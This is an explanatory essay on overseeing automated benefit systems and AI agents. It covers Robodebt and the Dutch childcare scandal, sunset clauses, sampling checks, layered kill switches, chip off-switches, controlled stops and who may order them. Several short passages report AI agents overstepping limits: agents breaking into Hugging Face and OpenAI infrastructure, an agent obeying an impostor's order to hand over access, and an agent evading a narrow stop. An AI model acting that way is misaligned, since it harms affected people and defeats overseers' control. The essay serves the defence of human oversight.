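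From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, repeatedly questioned the legal basis of averaging. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* dates the first of five important rulings by tribunal member Terry Carney to 8 March 2017. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that an appeal would have made the cases public. The government avoided that publicity by accepting each defeat. The tribunal could override individual debts, but it did not stop the scheme that produced them.

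The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government chose to "double down". The Australian Government's *Government Response* (2023) cites evidence that officials started 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so stopping at the start of 2017 would have prevented roughly four-fifths of them. The ministers who wrote the response belonged to a rival party and had reason to blame their predecessors, but these figures do not depend on their opinion.

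In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. The 2020 settlement covered about 400,000 people. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts total repayment and compensation, including the latest settlement, at A$2.4 billion. Much of this is money the state should never have demanded, but the latest settlement also sets aside up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. The first attempt at compensation also needed correcting, and the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside several of its own 2021 orders when it approved the new settlement.

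### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that the office gave parents no reasons and treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion. Officials used discriminatory risk profiles to decide whom to investigate, but the harshest part of the policy, full repayment for a small mistake, did not depend on software.

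In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman gave an early public warning, criticising the treatment of more than 200 families and calling for compensation. By then some of the flaws in the law were over a decade old. The parliamentary inquiry found that the legislature had limited people's access to justice and would not fix its own laws, and that administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was but still failed to protect people. Members of parliament and journalists had pushed for a tougher line on fraud. In Australia the tribunal ruled against the government, but Dutch parents struggled to find any institution that would take their side.

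People staffed the Dutch tax office, the courts and parliament, and any of them could have used their discretion, but for years they did not. This complicates the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because it shows that human involvement is not a sufficient safeguard, although replacing those people with software could still remove the ones who eventually objected.

The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but removing the government, which was Popper's remedy, did not quickly repair the harm. The state had promised each victim at least €30,000, yet three years later victims were still complaining about delays. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts had removed 3,104 children from affected families, while another of its articles from the same month puts the number at over 1,600. Of 722 families who had asked for help,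 30 had obtained extended visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children had returned home. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired the inquiry, told parliament that the damage could not be repaired in every case.

### Do expiry dates lead to real review?

Either government could have stopped its scheme at any time, but neither had to decide whether to continue it. A *sunset clause* forces that decision by making a power lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

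Most of the evidence on expiry dates comes from legislation, and it is mixed. Colorado passed the first American sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had copied it by the early 1980s. Several later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Kysar (2006) argues in *The Sun Also Rises* that expiry dates in tax law can even strengthen interest groups, because each renewal gives lobbyists and legislators another chance to make deals.

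Expiry dates in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, led to both routine renewals and a real review. Sixteen of the act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two, which it then renewed several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

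The expiry date gave Congress an occasion to act, but the outcome changed only because of new information. A sunset clause for an AI agent will therefore probably lead to routine renewals unless the agency collects evidence of the agent's errors before the mandate expires. The agency also needs another way to do the agent's work, because without one managers will renew the mandate regardless of the evidence.

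### Staged delegation and parallel running

*Staged delegation* means giving a system a small share of the work and increasing that share only when the results are good enough. If the benefits agency starts the agent on 500 claims a day, the misread housing rule causes ten wrongful refusals a day instead of 200, so after ten days it has harmed 100 people instead of 2,000.

Canada's Auditor General found in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) that the executives in charge of Phoenix cancelled a pilot in one department that could have exposed the system's faults. This kind of evidence is suggestive but not strong, because inquiries rarely examine projects that succeeded without a pilot.

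In *parallel running*, the old procedure continues alongside the new one so that people can compare the results. The agency can duplicate just a random sample of decisions. If an agent wrongly refuses a share *p* of claims, the chance that a sample of *n* claims contains none of these refusals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2% and *n* is 150, that chance is about 5%. Six caseworkers who each decide 25 claims a day could cover 150 claims on the first day, with about a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one wrongful refusal.

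One disagreement might be an ordinary slip. But within three days the caseworkers could expect to find about nine disagreements, all on housing costs, and the agent would have refused 600 people instead of 2,000. The caseworkers need to decide before they see the agent's answer, since otherwise they may just agree with it. The comparison also fails if they misread the rule in the same way as the agent.

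A parallel run that ends after the launch would have missed this fault, because the housing rule changed later. Sampling has to continue as long as the agent is in use, and claims under a new rule should go back to the first stage.

### Records, appeals and compensation

Good records make repair much faster. In the ten days before anyone notices the fault, the agent decides 100,000 claims. If the agency cannot tell which ones the misread rule affected, it must review them all, which would take 100 caseworkers 40 working days. If the agency had logged which rule the agent applied to each claim, and 8,000 of the decisions were refusals under the new housing rule, the same caseworkers could review those in a little over three days.

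Appeals also need a way for a ruling in one case to affect the others. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that departments identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and tell senior officials about them, and that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings. It also recommends that officials not collect a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to. For automated decisions, it calls for a clear path to review and for access to the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

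These proposals address the failures the commission found, but they have little track record so far. The Australian government accepted all 56 of the commission's formal recommendations, some only in principle. In March 2026 the MP Kate Chaney was still calling, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, for a law on automated decisions. The commissioner wrote that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

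Compensation helps victims and can also change how officials behave. If the unit that runs the agent has to pay for the agent's errors, it has a reason to find them early. The Dutch inquiry described the opposite incentive, with officials benefiting from finding more people to accuse.

### A tested exit plan

An exit plan sets out who will do the work after an agency stops using a system, what data they will use and what it will cost. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have and test such plans for outside technology that supports critical functions. The rule is too recent for anyone to know whether the plans work in a real emergency.

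A test can reveal obstacles that are not apparent from a written plan. The supplier may have promised to hand over all case histories, but the agency won't know whether it can read them until it loads them into another system. During the test, the agency would also have to choose which claims its remaining caseworkers should decide first.

### A delegation rule for the benefits agency

The agency could combine these tools in a short rule:

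- The agent may decide claims until 30 September 2027. Its credentials expire on the same day, and only a signed decision by the agency's director can renew them.
- It starts with 500 claims a day. Claims under a new or amended rule return to that limit until the agency has checked the results.
- Every working day, caseworkers decide 150 random claims without seeing the agent's answers, and the agency publishes the rate of disagreement.
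- For seven years, the agency keeps the claim, the rule applied, the model version and the letter for each decision, in a format it can read without the supplier.
- When an appeal succeeds, the agency searches for other claims with the same fault, and it does not recover money that a claimant disputes.
- By 30 June 2027, the agency runs for two days without the agent, using exported records. If the test fails, any renewal lasts at most three months.
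- The unit that runs the agent pays into a repair fund, which covers the cost of reviewing and compensating the cases that could build up before anyone finds a fault.

The size of the fund depends on how quickly the agency detects errors. If the agency wrongs 200 people a day, a fault lasts 20 working days and each case costs £200 on top of the arrears, the fund needs £800,000. If the daily sample cuts detection to five days, £200,000 is enough, so the unit saves money by keeping the sample going.

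The exit test comes three months before the expiry date because a failure in the last week would leave the director with no real choice but to renew. Even then, she may be tempted to keep granting three-month renewals. The agency could limit her to two in a row and require outside approval for a third, although that approval may also become routine if thousands of households would otherwise go unpaid.

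## What can be switched off, and how is it done safely?

An expiry date ends an agent's mandate on a planned day, but if the benefits agency discovers that its agent is refusing valid claims, it has to act within minutes. It can intervene at several points, and each intervention stops a different part of the work while the rest continues.

Refineries and chemical plants have used emergency shutdown systems for decades to halt operations when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) examines possible switches at each layer of AI technology and links them to these systems.

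### Six places to stop an agent

| Where | What stops | How fast | What keeps running | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capability | One tool or type of action | Seconds to minutes | All other functions | The organisation using the agent |
| One user's access | That user's requests | Seconds | The service for everyone else | The service provider |
| Credentials | New actions through the agent's accounts | At once, or when a temporary pass expires | The model, the program and instructions already sent | The owner of each account |
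| Model service | New output from the model | 35 seconds at most in OpenAI's research system | The program and requests already issued | The model provider |
| Data centre | Everything in the building | Minutes, or much longer with backup power | Copies elsewhere | The building's operator, partly the power company |
| Chip (proposed) | Computation on that chip | When its current licence runs out | Chips without the switch | Whoever issues the licences |

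The mildest of these stops removes a single capability, such as the agent's power to refuse claims. Tesla did something similar in December 2023, when the American road safety regulator recalled two million of its cars over their Autosteer feature. Perez explains that the "recall" was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and that every car stayed on the road. However, an agent may find a way around such a narrow stop. If it can no longer refuse claims but can still edit the claims database, it might mark a claim as closed, which has the same effect on the claimant.

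A provider can cut off one user only if it can tell its users apart. The American export-control order of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew its two models from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. It restored access in stages until 1 July.

Credentials raise a similar problem. If the agent logs in as a caseworker, cancelling the login locks her out too. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity, with permissions for its task only. How quickly cancellation takes effect depends on the service the agent is using. Some services check the agent's credentials on every request, but others issue a temporary pass that works until it expires. If the bank's passes last 15 minutes, the agent can keep making payments for up to 15 minutes after the agency cancels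 its credentials.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a switch at the level of the model service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes how it works. Every job that uses a model has an identity number. Before the model answers a request, the software that runs it checks with Control Room whether that job may continue, and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. OpenAI says that a stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic. An agent that decides 10,000 claims in an eight-hour day would decide about twelve in that time.

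Control Room halts the model but not the program that uses it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that a stopped job's code keeps running and can keep requesting output. If the program already has a list of payments, it may be able to send them without the model. Someone also has to know which job to stop. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

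Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that cutting the electricity is at best a weak backstop in the United States. Officials would first have to find the building where the system runs, and neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its power quickly. In two recent cases, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power. A power cut can also corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it interrupts service for every other customer in the building.

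Stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and cutting its network connection may be more effective. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in August 2026 guidance that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

### Copies and instructions that escape a central switch

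A provider can stop a model only on computers it controls, which excludes every downloaded copy of published weights. Control Room could not stop such a copy, because the copy would never contact it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider models that run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be hard to use elsewhere. They rate the idea's technological readiness as low.

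Shutting down an agent also doesn't stop work it has already sent elsewhere, because another organisation's system now has the instruction. If the agent has asked a bank to pay a claimant at midnight, the bank will pay even if the agent is no longer running. The same is true of a letter at the printer's or a task scheduled on another server. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

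Instructions that are still pending are easier to deal with than published weights because the agency knows who has them. It can ask the bank to hold the midnight payments if it has a list of them and the bank has agreed to accept such requests. The agency therefore needs switches in other organisations' systems as well as its own.

### Off-switches in chips

An off switch inside the chip could in principle stop even a stolen or published model, because every model needs chips to run. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new AI chip. Each block is a *dead man's switch*, which lets a machine run only while someone keeps renewing permission. This design doesn't rely on an off signal, which nobody can reliably send to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

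Each block holds a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The random number changes every time, so an owner can't reuse an old licence.

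An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas breaking into a computer system usually requires finding only one weakness. The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The engineering obstacles are considerable:

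- The switches would exist only in future chips, so chips already in use would keep working without them.
- An attacker might interfere with the blocks by means of lasers or changes in voltage, or edit the circuits directly. Petrie expects the number of blocks to make this impractical on a large scale, but his most ambitious scenario includes states that help to make the chips.
- Someone could hide a back door in the design. Petrie would have inspectors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips.
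- Whoever steals the signing keys can issue unlimited licences, and whoever destroys every copy disables the chips permanently. He suggests backups in several places, and requiring several parties to sign together.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down legitimate users. But a chip with three days left on its licence can keep running for three days after the authoriser decides to stop it. That may be fast enough to prevent someone from training a dangerous model over several months, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is emptying a bank account.

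*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares Petrie's design with one that puts all enforcement in a single processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The single processor is probably easier to inspect, but it gives an attacker one target instead of thousands. Neither design is close to use. Barnett and colleagues found in 2025 that hardware mechanisms of this kind lacked even working prototypes, but saw no technological hurdle to data-centre controls. Petrie also leaves open who should authorise the chips, which may be harder to settle than the circuit design.

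### Throttling, rollback and shutdown

Operators must choose how to stop a system as well as where. *Throttling* slows it down, for instance by limiting the agent to 50 decisions an hour so that caseworkers can check them all. A *rollback* replaces the current version with an earlier one. A *full shutdown* ends all activity. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, allows a less drastic shutdown by letting users turn off only the AI component while the rest of the system keeps running. CSIRO cautions that turning the component on and off repeatedly can harm systems that work in real time.

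A rollback can cause harm even if the earlier version used to work. One contributed to the loss of more than $460 million by Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. According to an October 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the trouble began when a technician installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a disused function, which was activated by messages meant for the new code. The function kept sending orders to the market because it had no working check for whether it had bought or sold enough.

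Knight's staff did not know which code was at fault, so they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This restored the old code, including the old function, but the servers were still receiving the new messages, so they started sending unwanted orders too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have stopped the orders while the staff looked for the cause.

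Machine safety engineers distinguish between abrupt and controlled stops. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, since a machine that still has power could start again. Category 0 isn't always best. On the Washington Metro's escalators, an ordinary stop brought the steps to rest over about a metre and a half, but the emergency button stopped them at once and could throw riders off their feet.

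In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because the materials are hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. If someone cuts all the power, the cooling may stop while the reaction continues, and the vessel may burst. Operators therefore follow a written sequence, which might be to stop the feed, keep cooling until the reaction has died down, release the pressure and only then switch off the pumps. If they fail to act, an automatic system shuts the plant down in a set sequence, and relief valves and containment walls provide further protection.

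For an AI agent, the choice depends on how much harm it can do during a controlled stop. Suppose the stop takes 20 minutes and, in the worst case, the benefits agent keeps working throughout. It will decide another 417 claims and wrongly refuse about eight, which caseworkers can correct before the letters go out. But if the agent is emailing one medical file a minute to strangers, 20 people will permanently lose their privacy in the same 20 minutes. Then the agency should cut the connection at once and sort out the half-finished payments later.

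### When silence means stop

A stop signal can get lost, so engineers often design systems to treat a missing signal as an order to stop. Perez found an early example of this in the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898. If a train broke down, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. He also had to fix small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail at set distances. The driver of a following train had to stop when he ran over one, then proceed cautiously. If he saw no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

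Many chemical plants use the same *fail-safe* principle. Their safety valves need power to stay in the operating position, so a power cut or broken wire moves the plant towards its safe state. Control Room also halts model output if Control Room itself fails, and Petrie's chips stop working when licences no longer arrive.

Permissions that expire cause more false stops. If the agency's agent needs a fresh permission every minute, a two-minute network fault will halt 10,000 people's claims even if the agent is working properly. A longer interval avoids this but lets a faulty agent run for longer after someone withdraws permission.

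Stopping isn't always the safe state. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out. An agent that decides benefits claims can simply stop, but one that runs a hospital's ventilation should leave the fans at their last safe setting.

The Lac-Mégantic disaster shows what can happen when nobody secures a system after stopping it. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following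 the railway's instructions. Because no other locomotive was running, the air leaked away and, shortly before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Shutting down the burning locomotive was reasonable in itself, but it also shut off the only source of brake pressure. The brakes needed that pressure to hold, so losing it released the train. A fail-safe brake would have gripped harder when the pressure dropped. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure unattended trains.

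Software can have hidden dependencies of the same kind. Suppose the benefits agent puts doubtful payments on hold and renews each hold every hour. If the agency stops the agent and nobody takes over the renewals, the holds will lapse and the bank will send the money. Operators need to know what an agent is preventing, as well as what it is doing, before they stop it.

### Keeping the switch separate

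If an agent's own program receives the stop command and decides how to respond, a fault in that program may also disable the stop. Perez argues that the agent should be unable to judge whether a valid command applies to it, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. In practice, this means putting the kill switch on different machines, under accounts the agent cannot use.

This precaution matters more now that agents can attack their surroundings. OpenAI says its models compromised parts of its research infrastructure during the July tests, and it has since installed Control Room across that infrastructure. Control Room's computers and accounts therefore need protection from the agents it is supposed to stop. Human attackers have targeted safety systems too. In 2017 investigators discovered Triton, malware designed to reprogram the controllers that shut down a petrochemical plant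 in an emergency.

Several switches give much better protection than one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the agency has three ways to stop payments, and each has a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if staff need the same login system to use any of them, and that system is unavailable 5% of the time, the chance of total failure rises to about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. The agency could avoid this by arranging for the bank to stop payments when a named official telephones.

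### Stopping the benefits agent in order

On Tuesday at eleven, the agency decides on a controlled stop. The agent has 400 payments in its queue. The bank has already accepted 150 of them, but the agent's program has not yet received the confirmations.

1. **New claims.** The website continues to accept claims and gives each claimant a dated receipt, but it puts the claims in a holding queue that the agent can't read.
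2. **Credentials.** Staff cancel every key that lets the agent, its sub-agents or its scheduled tasks make decisions, send letters or pay money. They leave one key that can only read the bank's confirmations. They then attempt a payment of one penny with a cancelled key to check that the bank rejects it.
3. **Queued payments.** The program collects the confirmations, which show that 150 payments have gone through. The finance team takes over the other 250, using its own account, and pays those that a caseworker approves. It also takes over the holds on doubtful payments. Staff then cancel the last key.
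4. **Records.** Before shutting down any server, staff copy the decisions, logs, queue and agent's memory to storage that the agent has never had access to.
5. **Weights.** The agency stops using the model and asks the supplier to keep that exact version. Investigators can then run old claims through it to find out which ones it misjudges. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to preserve weights and usage data when the government orders a stop.
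6. **Notice to claimants.** The agency tells people whether their payment has gone through, when a caseworker will look at their claim and how to get urgent help.

If the agency did this in reverse, it would first tell all claimants that payments had stopped, although 150 were on their way and the agent was still refusing claims. Some people would apply again, creating duplicate claims. The supplier would then delete the model, so nobody could use it to trace the faulty refusals. Next, staff would shut down the servers that hold the records, and the agent would go on acting without leaving a log. They would empty the payment queue, but the agent could refill it because it would still have its keys. They would cancel the keys only after that, and new claims would keep reaching the agent throughout.

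The agency would also have lost track of which payments had gone through. Staff would know that 400 had been waiting, but not that the bank had accepted 150 of them. If they reissued all 400, at an average of £312 each, they would pay 150 people twice and lose £46,800 unless the money came back. If they reissued none, 250 households would not be paid.

The notice comes last in the list because the agency can't say anything useful about payments before it has checked them. It should probably send a short acknowledgement earlier. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Benefits claimants who hear nothing may also take risks, such as borrowing at a high rate to pay the rent.

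### Is "kill switch" the wrong phrase?

Many specialists object that the phrase "kill switch" describes something that can't exist. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch was nearly impossible to build, and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

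Besides the image of a single red button, Perez objects to the suggestion that a system is either on or off. An agent's model, program and accounts often belong to different firms, so halting one part can leave the others running, and someone has to coordinate the firms. The Conficker worm, which began to spread between computers in November 2008, shows how hard such coordination can be. Containing it required voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. One participant said the group couldn't force members to do anything because they would leave.

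These objections are convincing against a single switch for all AI, but much weaker against a set of stops for one agent. The benefits agency can stop wrongful refusals of its own claims without finding every copy of the model in the world. It can cancel the agent's keys in case the program keeps running without the model, and have the bank hold payments sent before then. No single stop is complete, but each covers some of what the others miss. The phrase is still useful for such a set if it means that people can stop the agent without its cooperation, though that requirement is hard to meet even for a single agency.

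Layered stops, however fast, can't reach published copies of the model or undo completed actions. Developers and agencies can limit those risks only beforehand, by restricting what they release and what they let an agent do without approval.

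## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence?

A way to stop an agent is of little use until someone has the right to order a stop. At the benefits agency, a caseworker may be the first to notice wrongful refusals, an engineer can cancel the agent's keys, and the director is responsible for the 10,000 people a day who would have to wait if it stopped. If the agency has not settled which of them decides, they may spend the morning arguing while the agent keeps refusing claims.

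Perez breaks the problem into four questions, which he applies to escalators, chemical plants and railways as well as AI systems:

- What can people stop, at what point, how fast and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging or disputing that evidence?

Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, and nobody needs training to recognise the danger. Deciding who may stop an AI agent, and on what evidence, is harder because the developer, the organisation using it and the company that owns the servers can each stop only part of the system and see only part of what the agent is doing.

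### Refinery workers and railway passengers

In an American refinery, the worker who first smells gas usually can't order a shutdown. Federal rules assign that job to "qualified operators", because an abrupt stop can itself cause a release. Other workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), but their refusal doesn't shut down the plant.

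After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California began requiring refinery employers to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard. Employers must also give the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Workers can then report the hazards they see to an operator who knows how to shut the unit down without making matters worse.

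Railways have long let people with less training than a driver order a stop. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required gatekeepers and fog-signalmen, as well as drivers and guards, to carry detonators on duty, and any of them could put a danger signal on the line. On a current British train, a passenger who pulls the alarm at a platform applies the brakes directly. Between stations, the driver decides whether to brake, because a passenger who sees the carriage filling with smoke may not know how far away the next platform is.

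The two industries probably treat bystanders differently because a false stop can do more harm at a refinery than on a railway. One British train operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious uses of the alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways can tolerate that and fine the culprits, but a needless refinery shutdown could start a fire.

Both arrangements fail if the people who receive a warning misread it or don't respond. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms reached the control room, but the staff blamed them on a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed four workers. At Clapham Common station in London in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers climbed out of a smoky train that had stopped partly in the tunnel.

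The benefits agency could use both models. Any caseworker could pause refusals for one type of claim, which does little harm if she is wrong. She could also recommend a full shutdown to a duty manager, who would have to answer within the hour. Unlike a railway, the agency would also have to check who is giving the order. Perez describes a case in which an impostor copied the display name of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down, erase its files and hand over administrator access. The agent did all three.

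### How likely must the danger be?

People should order a stop when they expect it to prevent more harm than it causes. Four quantities determine when that is:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real.
- *H* is the harm it will do if nobody stops the system.
- *f* is the share of that harm that a stop would avert.
- *C* is the cost of stopping, which arises whether or not the danger is real.

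If the system keeps running, the expected loss is *pH*. If someone stops it, the loss is *C* plus the harm that the stop comes too late to avert, which is *p*(1 − *f*)*H*. Stopping is therefore better when

*C* + *p*(1 − *f*)*H* < *pH*

and subtracting *p*(1 − *f*)*H* from both sides and dividing by *fH* gives the stopping threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*fH*)

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to halt a model that thousands of firms use. Stopping it would cost them $50 million. The feared failure would do $2 billion of harm, and a stop would avert half of it. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 50 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 5%. If the regulator thinks the failure is 10% likely, she should order the stop, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. An unnecessary stop therefore does not by itself show that she judged badly.

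The benefits agency's earlier threshold of one in twenty assumed that a stop would avert all of the day's harm. If half the harm can no longer be averted by the time the manager acts, the threshold doubles to one in ten. Waiting for better evidence can also raise the threshold. If a day's investigation reduces the share of harm that the regulator can still avert from a half to a quarter, her threshold rises from 5% to 10%, so she needs stronger evidence to justify the same stop.

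Partial stops need less evidence than full ones. Suppose the regulator could instead slow the model down, at a cost of $5 million, and avert 30% of the harm. Slowing it down is worthwhile if the danger is more than 0.8% likely. A full stop costs $45 million more and averts another $400 million of harm, so she should prefer it only if the danger is more than about 11% likely. Between those two probabilities, she should slow the model down and keep investigating.

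People have to estimate the formula's inputs, and for a kind of failure that has never happened, they may disagree about *H* by a factor of ten in either direction. In the regulator's case, that would move the threshold anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. The formula also puts lives and money on one scale, which some people will reject. It is still useful for finding out what a disagreement is about, since two officials who both think the danger is 10% likely may differ only over how much harm a stop would do.

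### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose the agency gives three people the power to stop its agent. Each, judging independently, would order a stop in 90% of real emergencies and 2% of false ones. If any one of them can order a stop, the agency misses a real emergency only when all three fail to act, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. But the chance that at least one of them orders a stop in a false emergency is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

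If two of the three people must agree to order a stop, the agency misses an emergency when none or only one of the three acts. The chance of this is 0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1², or 2.8%. False stops fall to 0.1%, because two people must make the same mistake at once.

These figures change a great deal if the three don't judge independently, for example because they all read the same dashboard or report to the same manager. The last two columns of the table show the figures if the three act as one person in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half.

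| Who must act | Missed stops, independent | False stops, independent | Missed stops, half shared | False stops, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, alone | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| All three | 27.1% | under 0.001% | 18.6% | 1.0% |

If half their judgements are shared, missed stops become about fifty times as common under the any-one rule, and false stops become about nine times as common under the two-person rule. If the three always agreed, every rule would give the same result as one person acting alone. Adding a fourth person who reads the same dashboard would therefore achieve little. The agency would do better to choose people who see different evidence, such as a caseworker who handles complaints, an engineer who reads the logs and an auditor who checks random claims.

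The best rule also depends on how often alarms are real. By the regulator's figures, a missed stop costs a net $950 million (the $1 billion in harm it would have averted, minus the $50 million cost of stopping), and a false stop costs $50 million. If the keyholders judge independently, the any-one rule is better when more than about one alarm in ten is real. Otherwise, the two-person rule is better. An organisation can also combine the rules by letting any one person slow the system down but requiring two to agree before shutting it off.

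### What existing laws require

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible.

| Law | Who stops what | What justifies it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An organisation suspends its own use of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | Duty to suspend postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
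| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users shut down at the request of a central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Yes |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | An operator ends a violation on a minister's order | An investigation finds a breach | Since January 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | A provider suspends its service on a regulator's order | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | Since August 2023 |
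| China, human-like AI measures | A provider limits or stops its service | A major security threat | Since July 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers suspend or recall a system, and the state can require it | A serious incident | Since March 2026 |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider revokes a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI content | Since August 2026 |

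The EU has the most detailed provisions. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), organisations that use these systems must stop using a system and inform the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow its instructions.

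Neither duty applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act lists by name, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The later date covers AI built into products already regulated by other EU safety laws.

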